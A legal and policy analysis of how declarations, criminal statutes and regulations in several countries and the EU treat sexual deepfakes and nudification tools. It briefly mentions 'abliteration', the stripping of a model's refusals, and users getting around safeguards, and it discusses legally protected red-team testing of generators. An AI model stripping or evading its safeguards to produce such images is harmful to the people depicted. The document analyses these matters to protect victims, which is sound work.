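The most recent declaration differs from the earlier ones. In November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron's office, the Élysée, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It concerns frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The signatories promise to develop common methods for evaluating these models, disclose known risks, allow independent testing where appropriate, and share information about serious incidents. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which reproduces the full text. The text does not contain the words "offence", "criminal", "deepfake" or "sexual".

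The drafters singled out cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as forms of misuse. They also called for legal frameworks to clarify who is accountable for "large-scale damages". The harm that one fake image does to one woman would hardly count as large-scale, however severe it is for her.

In one passage that has some bearing on sexual deepfakes, developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Someone could use a model altered this way to make sexual images of a real person. The companies "commit" to disclosing what their models can do, but they only "acknowledge" this risk. Two signatories, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, make image and video generators, but the company behind Grok did not sign.

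*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks effective enforcement. Stronger enforcement would make almost no difference to sexual deepfakes, because the signatories made no enforceable promises about them.

| Text | How it words its expectations | Whom it addresses | What it contains on sexual deepfakes or related abuse |
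|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | "Should" | Member states and all AI actors, including end-users | Gender equality and redress, with no explicit mention of technology-facilitated gender-based violence |
| African Union strategy (2024) | Encourages safeguards | Member states | Deepfakes as a general risk, with no link to gender |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Acknowledges a need to act | UN member states | Gender-based violence online, in a separate section from AI |
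| Freedom Online Coalition statement (2025) | Calls for safeguards | Governments | Intimate-image abuse as a risk that AI enables |
| Canada's AI strategy (2026) | "Canada will" | The Canadian government itself | Deepfakes as a form of sexual violence, and a promise of legal tools |
| Paris Call (2026) | "Commit" | Policymakers, researchers and developers of frontier models | Nothing |

How firmly a text is worded is a poor guide to how useful it is to a victim. The Paris Call uses one of the firmest verbs but contains nothing on deepfakes. UNESCO uses the weaker "should", but at least applies it to users.

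The subject of a text seems to matter more than its date. Canada signed the Paris Call five months after publishing a strategy that treats deepfakes as sexual violence, so the government had probably not forgotten the problem. The strategy covers the effects of AI on Canadians generally, whereas the Paris Call covers the safety of a few very powerful models. The *Children First Declaration* (2026), which the Paris Peace Forum launched the day after the signing, does mention "sexual and gender-based violence" as one of several harms that can affect a child for life.

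### Texts on violence against women

Governments might also deal with sexual deepfakes in their policies on violence against women, but Schnidrig reviewed those too and found that many did not mention AI. A 2018 resolution of the UN Human Rights Council dealt with online harassment, surveillance and hacking, and a 2020 UN General Assembly resolution on violence against women recognised online sexual harassment, but neither mentioned deepfakes. In 2023 the UN's Commission on the Status of Women urged governments to regulate AI and acknowledged that it can worsen gender-based violence.

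Schnidrig concludes that the two fields work in isolation and that neither covers the victims. This is partly right, but a text on violence, like a criminal offence, can be technology-neutral. Leaving out the word "deepfake" creates a gap only if the wording is too narrow to include deepfakes.

More recent texts on violence, such as the EU's 2024 directive, are much more specific than the AI strategies. In December 2025 the body that monitors the Inter-American convention on violence against women adopted a model law on digital violence as a template for governments in the Americas. It covers deepfakes, the non-consensual sharing of intimate content and digital extortion, and sets out duties for states to investigate and punish such acts and provide reparations. It also makes online platforms responsible for tasks such as preserving evidence and cooperating with the authorities.

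The model law is also soft law, but it describes the acts that governments should punish. Soft-law status therefore cannot explain why AI strategies are so vague about sexual deepfakes. Specialists in violence against women drafted the model law, so the contrast gives more support to the explanations based on scope and on how ministries divide their work.

Neglect is still a possible explanation. The resolutions of 2018 and 2020 came after sexual deepfakes had become publicly known, and their drafters were specialists too. The drafters may have thought the problem was minor, or assumed that general language about online abuse would cover it.

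### Strategies and penal codes

These studies measure what governments wrote about AI. Schnidrig states that the comparison covers the content of the documents, not how governments implemented or enforced them. In Italy, policy documents and the law differ widely. The country's AI policy framework touches on only one of Schnidrig's nine themes, yet its law includes an offence that refers to AI by name. A search of AI policies would also miss the general Dutch article on sexual images.

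Counting mentions can also overstate protection. Any count of texts that mention sexual deepfakes would include Canada's strategy, although it gives the police nothing to use. A policy study can also misdescribe the criminal law. Schnidrig says Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 penalises both creating and distributing sexually explicit deepfakes, but Parliament did not introduce the creation offence for adult victims until the Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025.

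That offence had been in force in England and Wales for nine months when the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call. The Call gives no indication that the offence exists.

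## Comparison of statutes: how countries define the crime

England and Wales, South Korea, Australia, the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Ireland all punish at least some people who share a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person in it. Their laws differ mainly on acts before sharing, such as making or keeping one. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it on their phone risks seven years in prison in South Korea, but the US federal offence does not apply to them.

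### The offences side by side

Maximum prison terms range from six months for creating a sexual deepfake in England and Wales to ten years for sharing one in Canada, according to the English statutes and Bailie's briefing of August 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Acts covered | Consent and state of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Creating, requesting, sharing, threatening to share, supplying a tool | No consent and no reasonable belief in it; for threats, intent to cause fear or recklessness about it | 6 months for creating, requesting and basic sharing; 2 years for threats and for sharing with certain motives; 3 years for tools |
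| South Korea | Creating, sharing, possessing, buying, viewing | Against the person's will; knowingly, for possessing and viewing | 7 years for creating; 3 years for possessing or viewing |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting | No consent | 6 years; 7 if the sender also created or altered the material |
| South Australia | Creating, sharing, threatening to share | For threats, intent to arouse fear or reckless indifference | 2 years; 1 year for threats |
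| United States (federal) | Publishing, threatening to publish | Knowingly, without consent | 2 years |
| Florida | Generating, soliciting, possessing in order to promote | Wilfully, without consent; for possession, a malicious purpose | 5 years |
| Canada | Sharing, and threatening to share in some circumstances | No consent | 10 years |
| Netherlands | Making, possessing, sharing | Intentional and unlawful making; a sharer must have known, or had reason to know, how the image came about, or known that publication would do harm | 1 year for making or possessing; 2 years for sharing |
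| Ireland | Sharing, threatening to share | No consent, plus intent to cause harm or recklessness about it | 7 years |

The countries with the longest maximum sentences do not have the broadest laws. Canada and Ireland punish distribution severely, but these offences do not cover a person who only makes the picture. One likely reason for the high maximums is that both offences also cover real photographs, so the maximum has to be high enough for the worst leak of one. Courts can also sentence far below the maximum. The Dutch maker who received 180 hours of community service had also distributed his video, an offence that carries up to two years in prison.

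In Australia and the United States, federal and state law can differ on whether making a sexual deepfake is a crime. Australian federal law applies only once somebody transmits the material, while Victoria, New South Wales and South Australia also punish people who make it. The US federal offence, in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, begins at publication, but Florida punishes whoever generates the image.

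As of 2023, 48 American states had some law on image-based sexual abuse, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), but that count doesn't show how many of the laws cover deepfakes. States began passing them in the early 2010s in response to websites that specialised in "revenge porn", which mostly meant real pictures, so some of the laws may not cover deepfakes. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) found that only some states punish people for creating fake intimate images of adults. Mai and several of her co-authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

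### What changed in 2026

England and Wales changed their law the most. Creating or requesting a sexual deepfake became an offence in February, and supplying a tool to make one became an offence in June. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also contains several offences that ministers had not yet brought into force when the official site last revised its text. These include taking an intimate photograph of someone without consent and saving a copy of an intimate picture that the sender had set to disappear. Courts will be able to order an offender to delete an image or take it down, and Kingsley Napley (2026), a law firm, notes that ignoring such an order will be a crime.

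Northern Ireland's Justice Minister plans to amend a sentencing bill to make it an offence to create, request, share or threaten to share sexual deepfakes. The Scottish Government has consulted on making it an offence to create or request them. Bailie describes the Canadian and South Australian provisions as recent. EU members have until June 2027 to meet the directive's minimum standards on sharing and threats.

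South Korea has one of the broadest laws on sexual deepfakes and may extend it to sexual pictures of people who do not exist. Jung (2026), in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people*, reports that a bill to do this reached a parliamentary subcommittee in August.

### One set of facts under six laws

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's photograph to a nudification tool, keeps the nude picture it produces, and sends it to one friend some weeks later. The colleague knows nothing about it.

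| Law | The tool produces the picture | He keeps it | He sends it to one friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Offence | No separate offence | Offence |
| South Korea | Offence | Offence | Offence |
| Netherlands | Offence | Offence | Offence, if a private message counts as publication |
| Australia (federal) | No offence | No offence | Offence, in its more serious form |
| Ireland | No offence | No offence | Offence, if he intended harm or was reckless about it |
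| United States (federal) | No offence | No offence | Unclear |

In England and Wales, a person who uses an AI tool to make a sexual deepfake commits the offence of creating one when the image is generated. Uploading a photograph is not enough. If the tool refuses, the user has created nothing, and may not have committed the separate offence of requesting a deepfake either, because a request must be directed or made available to one or more people and a prompt to software may not qualify. Both offences are in the part of the Data (Use and Access) Act titled *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*.

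Keeping the picture is not a further offence in England, because Parliament has not made it a general crime to possess a deepfake of an adult. Sending it to even one friend is a further offence, because under the *Online Safety Act 2023* a person shares an image by giving or showing it to someone else "by any means". The law exempts intimate pictures that were already public with the person's consent. That wouldn't help him, even if the colleague had posted the original photograph herself, because she had never made the nude version public. If he sent it for the friend's sexual gratification, the maximum sentence rises from six months to two years.

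South Korean law applies at every step. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* explains that since the 2024 amendment, prosecutors no longer have to prove the maker meant to distribute the picture. Legislators added the word "knowingly" to the rule on possession and viewing to protect people who come across such material without realising what it is. The friend would also commit an offence by knowingly looking at the picture. In England, the friend would commit an offence by asking for the picture, but not by opening the message.

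Dutch law covers making and keeping a sexual deepfake, but it is less clear whether it covers sending one to a single person. Bailie describes the more serious Dutch offence as distribution, while Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, describes it as publication. A defence lawyer could argue that a message to one person is not publication.

The man could make the same argument under the American federal Act, because a prosecutor would have to show at least that he knowingly "published" the picture. A Florida prosecutor could avoid the problem by charging him with generating it.

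Under Australian federal law, a person can make and keep a sexual deepfake without committing the offence of sending one. If they send it, having also made it raises the maximum sentence from six years to seven.

If a man sends a friend a sexual deepfake of a colleague, his guilt under Ireland's seven-year offence depends on what he was thinking. He might say that the friend had promised to delete the picture and that he never expected the colleague to find out. The prosecutor could fairly argue that he was reckless, because anyone who sends such a picture knows it may spread. In England, the prosecutor would not need to prove recklessness.

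### Lack of consent or intent to harm

Legislators who require an intention to harm want to reserve the criminal law for people who are clearly to blame. A teenager who forwards a picture without thinking has behaved badly, but he is less to blame than a man who sets out to ruin a former partner.

In a November 2024 briefing for a House of Lords bill, McGlynn argues that a motive requirement makes police less likely to pursue a report, because they know they will need additional evidence. She bases this on experience with an earlier English offence of sharing sexual images. She sees the lack of consent as the wrong and argues that the law should define the offence around it.

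One objection to a law based on consent is that it invites defence lawyers to question a victim about her private life. Lord Parkinson, a government minister, raised this during debates on cyberflashing, the sending of unsolicited pictures of genitals. McGlynn answers that the same objection would apply to the basic offence of sharing intimate images, an offence the government accepted. She concedes that courts often pay too much attention to complainants' behaviour in sexual cases, but thinks investigators and courts should correct this and that weaker offences would not solve the problem.

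England's law on sharing combines the two approaches. The basic offence requires no motive, while two versions that do require one carry longer maximum sentences. If the prosecutor fails to prove the motive, the magistrates or jury can still convict on the basic offence. This seems a better design than a single offence that requires a motive, because doubt about the motive reduces the sentence without ending the case.

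Threats to post a sexual picture need a different test because consent is irrelevant to them. In England, the accused must intend to make the victim, or someone who knows the victim, fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about causing that fear. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the picture exists, which matters more now that anyone could make the picture minutes after the threat.

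### Creation without sharing

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended against making it a crime to create a sexual deepfake. Its two reasons, quoted by Reece-Greenhalgh in *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, were that such an offence would be hard to enforce and that an offence of sharing would deal with the most harmful consequences. Parliament followed this advice in 2023 but made creation a crime in 2025.

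Reece-Greenhalgh, a criminal lawyer writing while the creation offence was still a bill, expects the difficulty to be proving that a suspect made the image. Police may find a deepfake on a suspect's computer, and the suspect may say that somebody sent it. Since possession is not a crime, the police then have to reconstruct the file's history. They are also unlikely to be looking for the image, because its maker may be the only person who has seen it. Reece-Greenhalgh expects most cases to begin with a search for something else, or with a third party who gets into the device.

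The Act does not define "create". The closest existing term is "making", in the law on indecent photographs of children, which courts have read to include photocopying a picture, downloading it, or receiving it unasked on social media. If judges read "creating" in the same way, saving a copy of an adult deepfake would be a crime, although Parliament has not made possessing one an offence. Reece-Greenhalgh assumes that they will read it more narrowly, as producing a new image.

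McGlynn accepts that makers of sexual deepfakes are hard to identify and may live abroad. She replies that many offences are hard to enforce and that this one also has symbolic value. It makes clear to the public that the conduct is wrong and gives schools a basis for teaching about it. It also removes any doubt that the material is illegal, which matters for platforms' duties.

#### The free-expression objection

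*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) raises an objection from American constitutional law. Many state laws against sharing intimate images have faced challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts have largely upheld these laws under strict scrutiny, a demanding test that requires the state to show a compelling reason for restricting speech. The courts accepted that the states had such a reason because the laws prevented concrete harm to individuals whose intimate pictures someone had knowingly disclosed.

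According to the article, that reason does not easily apply to AI-generated images. The source is usually a photograph from a public social media account, often one that the person depicted posted herself, so nobody has betrayed a confidence. Without an invasion of privacy or an injury to a particular person, the justification fails. The argument is strongest against an offence that covers only creating an image, because the maker has not disclosed anything to anyone.

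McGlynn answers the free-expression objection by arguing that freedom of expression is not absolute and that sexual deepfakes are a form of abuse with little claim to protection as speech. She adds that making one uses a person's data without her consent. She also argues that the practice restricts women's own speech, because some withdraw from public life or post less online for fear of becoming a target.

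The point about data does not fully answer the objection that the photograph was public. McGlynn answers it better by claiming that the central wrong is to represent someone in the most private sphere of life without her consent. If she is right, the injury is the false sexual depiction itself, and it makes no difference whether the clothed photograph was secret. In the American argument, by contrast, there is an injury only if a secret was leaked.

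It is harder to say whether a picture harms someone who never learns about it. McGlynn points out that a digital file, unlike a fantasy, can leak through malice, accident or hacking. She also compares creating a sexual deepfake to voyeurism. Most countries punish a man who secretly films a woman undressing, even if he never shows the film to anyone.

The comparison with voyeurism is the stronger of these arguments because it applies even if there is no chance that the image will leak. The comparison is inexact, since a voyeur sees the victim's real body, while a deepfake shows a guess at it. Someone who thinks voyeurism is wrong because it exposes a real secret can therefore consistently reject an offence of creating deepfakes, but someone who thinks it is wrong because it uses another person sexually against her will has little reason to reject it.

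Reece-Greenhalgh worries about the offence's effect on adolescent boys, who are sexually curious, have easy access to the tools and may mean no harm. McGlynn replies that prosecutors have guidance limiting the use of criminal law against the young, and that police will get involved only if the picture comes to light. The second reply is slightly awkward for her case because Reece-Greenhalgh makes the same prediction about enforcement, and the fewer cases police find, the more the offence depends on its symbolic value.

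### "Intimate" or "sexually explicit"

English law protects people from fake images that show them in an "intimate state", a term that covers much more than pornography. It includes sexual acts, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. A person in underwear or in wet or transparent clothing counts as exposed. So does a person whose body parts are hidden by a black bar or digital sticker, if it covers no more than underwear would.

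The definition excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", though it still covers images of breastfeeding. It is therefore probably legal to make a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini on a beach, but not one of the same colleague in underwear, even though the two images might show the same amount of skin and cause the same distress. Any definition will exclude some images that closely resemble those it covers, but users of image generators can easily learn which images are excluded and make those instead.

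The Dutch law refers to images "of a sexual nature", while South Korean law defines the material by its effect. In an April judgment, the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) set out a charge under the possession offence, which covers material based on a person's face, body or voice that can arouse sexual desire or shame, against that person's will. This wording is flexible, but it leaves more to the judge than the English list of body parts does.

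The South Korean offence covers fake sexual recordings that use a cloned voice, and New South Wales law also covers intimate audio. The English offences apply only to images.

Even a wide definition of "intimate" may not cover sexual abuse that involves no nudity. Parliament closed this gap in the 2026 Act with a separate offence of sharing a "semen-defaced image", in which the person photographed may be fully clothed. A general reference to sexual or degrading images would have covered such images from the start, but its limits would have been less certain.

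### Naming AI or staying neutral

South Australia's offence covers AI-generated depictions. Naming the technology makes it clear that the law applies, which may help victims and police officers who are unsure. But it also lets defence lawyers dispute how the accused made the picture, and a fake made by hand may fall outside the law, as it would under Italy's offence.

Texas shows how the definition of an offence can leave gaps. Its 2023 offence covered a "deep fake video" made with intent to deceive. McGlynn pointed out that this wording did not explicitly cover still images, which nudification apps typically produce. She also thought that the required intent might excuse crude fakes, or makers who said they were joking. By August 2026, Bailie was describing the offence as one about "deep fake media".

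Victoria took the neutral approach. Its 2022 law covers making an intimate image by digital means, whatever the software, and includes the example of someone who superimposes a person's face onto a photograph of a naked person from an online magazine. The official English title of South Korea's provision, "Distribution of False Video Products" (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2024), does not refer to AI either.

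However, neutral wording is not always broad enough to cover deepfakes. Canada had to amend its offence of distributing intimate images to clearly cover them, and Italy's older law on leaked pictures did not fit them. Coverage depends on whether the legislature described a picture that appears to show a person or assumed that a camera had recorded something real.

England combines the two approaches. Its sharing offence covers both real and fake images. Mai and colleagues describe the law on creation as also neutral between the two, but its text is narrower. It covers only an image that "appears to be" a photograph of the person but is not merely one, which excludes real photographs and ordinary drawings. Until the new offence of taking intimate photographs comes into force, a general offence based on consent covers making a fake, but taking a real picture is a crime only if it falls under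 older laws on voyeurism and similar conduct.

The statutes give some support to the idea that AI strategies omit deepfakes because ordinary criminal law already deals with them. Dutch law fits this explanation best. English law fits it less well, because Parliament had to create new offences in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

### Supplying the tool

Ministers introduced the English tool offence as a "ban on nudification tools" (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*), but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is narrower. It criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering a "thing", which includes programs, electronic information and services, for use as a generator of fake intimate images. Purpose is decisive, and the test is whether a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that the accused supplied the thing for that use.

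This test is meant to separate an app that advertises undressing from a general photo editor that a user can misuse. A developer cannot avoid liability by privately intending an innocent use if the app's name, advertising and design all suggest otherwise. The ability to produce a nude image does not seem to be enough by itself.

The offence has no exception for tools that make images of consenting adults. The developer of such a tool must prove, as a defence, that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it to make images of anyone who has not consented. Internet companies that only carry or store a tool for others are exempt if they did not know about it and remove it promptly once they find out. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies that act abroad.

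Mai and colleagues compare other tests that American states have tried. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing this material, which seems easy to avoid, since a developer need only add another plausible use. Tennessee's law, which concerns child abuse images, covers tools designed to produce them. Minnesota prohibits whoever controls a website or program from letting users nudify an identifiable person, whatever the product was built for. The law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so that conventional editing software stays legal.

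Minnesota's approach protects victims best on paper, because it covers a general chatbot that undresses people in photos on request, even if its maker never wanted that. It also places the greatest burden on makers of general models, who would have to prevent this use while customers keep finding new ways around their safeguards.

English law applied to users before suppliers, but less than five months separated the creation offence from the tool offence. The order is therefore weak evidence that industry influence kept duties away from companies, and Parliament may have begun with the most familiar wrong.

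### Applying the definitions to AI systems

For adult victims, the crime depends on whether the image shows a particular person. Courts can usually decide this for a photograph, but it can be hard with AI-generated images. Jung describes a case in Goyang, near Seoul, in which prosecutors charged a man with sharing nude deepfakes of women in a Telegram chat room. His lawyer argued that AI had invented the women. The court found no proof that real victims existed and acquitted him.

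The South Korean bill would remove this problem of proof by punishing people who make or share sexual images of fictional people, if viewers could mistake the person for a real one. The maximum sentence for making them would be seven years, the same as for a deepfake of a real woman. But the crime would no longer depend on a lack of consent, since the image may not show any real person. A similar law would also face serious constitutional problems in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 2002 that purely synthetic sexual images, even of children, are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable child.

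Mai and colleagues find no guidance on how closely an image must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable. A face swap uses a real person's face, so the likeness is built in. A wholly generated face is harder to assess because it may partly reproduce a face from the training data. They cite a study of six face-generation systems in which software matched synthetic faces to real ones in every dataset. When people checked the matches, they disagreed about some of the resemblances, and some of the matched images contained no visible face. A similarity score therefore cannot replace human judgment. Bodies, tattoos and skin marks might help identify someone, but it is unclear whether researchers have tested them on synthetic images.

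English law treats data "capable of conversion" into an image as an image, so that nobody can evade the law by keeping pictures in a compressed file. This wording creates another difficulty, because an AI model is also data from which a user can produce images. If the model's weights, the numbers set during training, counted as convertible data, a person could be guilty of an image offence merely for distributing the model.

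Mai and colleagues doubt that a model is comparable to a compressed file, because a compressed file contains one particular picture, while a model's weights contain a general method for producing many. Models only occasionally memorise training pictures. In one experiment they cite, researchers looked for 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated training images and recovered only 109 near copies. It is still unclear whether LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a general model to a particular subject, behave differently. A user can train one on an ordinary computer with a few pictures of a colleague.

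LoRAs also complicate the law on tools. Somebody may combine a general image editor with a LoRA of one woman's face, neither of which is a nudification tool by itself. Investigators who seize both may struggle to say which is the illegal "thing". If the device contains no prompts, pictures or advertising, they will also struggle to show what the model was for. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions over image generators in England and Wales or the United States that could serve as a guide.

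The English law has been described as based on the intention behind the generator. This is not quite right for adult images, since the test refers to a reasonable person's view. But evidence is still a problem, because a reasonable person also needs circumstances to judge from.

Technical evidence may help distinguish people who made a sexual deepfake from people who only possess it. Some generators put an invisible watermark in every image. If police find a watermarked image on a seized device, they can use the watermark to identify the model that produced it, which, together with other evidence, can suggest that the device's owner made the image. This method fails if the model adds no watermark, and studies disagree on whether users can remove the watermark by retraining the model.

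#### Testing without committing the offence

A company can only find out whether its model will produce illegal images by trying to make them, and a tester who succeeds may have committed a crime. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a speaker in the House of Lords warning that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy" over such testing. The 2026 Act lets ministers create a defence for testers they authorise, which can cover creating and requesting fake images of adults, among other offences. According to Mai and colleagues, the scheme was not yet operating in November 2026. The United States has no comparable exemption.

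The gap also matters for the tool offence, because a developer can hardly prove it took "all reasonable steps" without having tested the product. Testers can partly avoid the problem for images of adults by using photographs of themselves or of colleagues who agree, since the English creation offence does not apply where the person consents. They have no such option for child abuse images, so researchers work with adult nudity or harmless pictures of children instead. Mai and colleagues warn that good results on these substitutes may not carry over to real abuse images, because a model may represent those differently and offenders may produce them by other methods.

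## Binding laws and treaties that create no offence

Several prominent laws on AI and online abuse are binding but not criminal. They expose companies to heavy fines or require governments to legislate, but a prosecutor cannot use them to charge someone who makes a sexual deepfake.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act is a statute, but much of it resembles a national strategy. It creates a headquarters led by the prime minister, provides for a national AI plan, and requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures. When someone's misuse of AI violates another person's rights, the government can look into the case and give companies guidance. The Act contains no fines for companies that ignore the guidance and no criminal penalties.

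The duty to cooperate is law, but it is vague, and no regulator can punish a breach. It rates only slightly higher than Canada's strategy on Abbott and Snidal's three measures. Japanese victims of sexual deepfakes still have some protection from the criminal law, because police have used older offences, such as defamation, to arrest people who posted such videos.

### The EU's labelling duty

The EU's AI Act has penalties. It regulates AI systems as products, much as other EU laws regulate toys or machines. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop a system and bring it to market, and on deployers, who use one in their work.

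Since 2 August 2026 deployers have had to label deepfakes, and providers have had to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The maximum fine for a missing mark is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

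A label does little for the woman in the picture, though the invisible marks could help police trace the tool.

### The ban on nudification apps

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on marketing or using AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

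Unlike the English offences, the ban covers audio, but it does not cover a fake of someone in underwear if no intimate part shows.

A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system whose purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks it if a system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from it without serious technical changes. The second rule covers general chatbots and image generators, much as Minnesota's law does. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards can include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse, all judged against the state of the art. An app intended for nude images of real people also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

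Open models, which anyone can download, are harder to regulate because developers largely lose control of them on release. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) supported the ban. But it warned that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse of an open model would stifle research and leave the market to a few large companies, as Köver reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). The new rules partly address this concern by making anyone who strips the safeguards out of an open model responsible for the altered version.

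#### Why a private user falls outside the ban

The AI Act prohibits using a system only when a deployer uses it to make the forbidden material. The Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, as Peralta Gutiérrez notes in *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (2026), and its definition of a deployer excludes them. A man who uploads a colleague's photograph to an app at home therefore does not breach the Act, although the company behind the app may.

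Someone who sells fake nudes for a living is acting professionally and would count as a deployer. It is less certain whether someone who posts a picture for thousands of strangers would too. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held, under data protection law, that putting personal information on an open web page was not a purely personal activity. A regulator might try the same argument about posting a deepfake.

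The regulation does not prevent prosecution under national criminal law. A member state may also attach penalties of a criminal nature to the ban, but it must not then punish anyone twice for the same conduct.

#### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce most of the ban. The Commission's AI Office handles systems from companies that also built the underlying model, and the Commission handles those built into the largest platforms and search engines. The Commission would therefore handle Grok inside X, while a national regulator would handle a small undressing site. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

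Some countries were better prepared for the ban than others. Germany's network regulator received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, Köver reports. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Austria had not named an authority, as its Green party complained on the first day (Grüne, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

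On the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, Mantzarlis reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026). They had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and his co-author, Benjamin Shultz, uploaded a photorealistic picture of a woman who did not exist to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard was having users confirm, often with a checkbox, that they had consent. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), Shultz concluded that the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

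The test shows that the sites were available, but it is weaker evidence that they broke the law. The ban protects identifiable people, and the test used a picture of an invented woman. A site could in theory accept her picture and refuse a real person's. That is unlikely for a site that relies on a checkbox, but a regulator would have to prove that the site accepts pictures of real people. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full insight into how the sites process photographs, or a legally protected way to test them with donated pictures of real people.

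A first-day test also cannot show what fines will achieve. One site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The others may be difficult to fine if their owners are abroad or hard to identify, but Mantzarlis found that the sites depend on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google. The Commission has started with large companies like these, using the Digital Services Act to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services.

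### Removal duties

A removal duty is a legal duty on a platform to take down reported material within a fixed time. The best-known example is in the American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which also makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026 platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image posted without consent, whether real or AI-generated. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The rule applies to sites and apps that host users' posts, but not to email or internet access providers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces it and can seek civil penalties.

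The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that platforms would take down lawful pictures too. Platforms have little time to check a request, and the Act protects them from liability for mistaken removals made in good faith. This is a real drawback, but a platform can restore a lawful picture, while it usually cannot recall a fake that people have already copied.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and to remove it swiftly once they know about it. The communications regulator, Ofcom, has enforced these duties since March 2025 and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain has since enacted a 48-hour limit for removal. India's platform rules allow less time.

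In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the operator of a nudification site, £50,000 for not checking that the site's visitors were adults. The fine, one of Ofcom's early ones, did not concern the women whose photographs those visitors uploaded. Ofcom has also investigated X over Grok.

EU law sets no fixed deadline for platforms to act on reports of illegal content. The Digital Services Act requires them to act, but its strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Shultz and colleagues point out that most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often outside the EU. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For other members, the only link was a page that placed their portrait or biography beside a nudification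 app. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that had already gone offline.

Even a strict deadline begins only when the victim finds the picture and reports it. It cannot help someone whose picture is passing between phones in a private chat. In Britain, the Online Safety Act defines illegal content by reference to offences, so a platform has to treat a deepfake as illegal only if posting it amounts to a crime. The American rule has its own definition of the images and does not depend on a conviction or a police report.

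### The EU directive on violence against women

Directive (EU) 2024/1385 comes closer to criminal law, but it is addressed to governments. Article 5 requires member states to make three kinds of intentional conduct a crime:

- Making images of a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities accessible to the public online, without that person's consent.
- Producing or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public without that person's consent.
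- Threatening to do either of these things in order to coerce someone.

The first two count only if the conduct is likely to cause the person serious harm. The maximum prison sentence must be at least one year.

The second item, which was written with deepfakes in mind, refers to sexual activity and does not mention nudity, so it is doubtful whether it covers the typical product of a nudification app, an image of a woman standing naked. A court might apply the first item instead if it accepts that a synthetic body shows the intimate parts "of a person". The directive does not cover a man who makes a picture and keeps it, and probably does not cover one who sends it to a single friend, because neither has made it accessible to the public. The AI Act does not cover them either, because they are private users, so only national law can apply.

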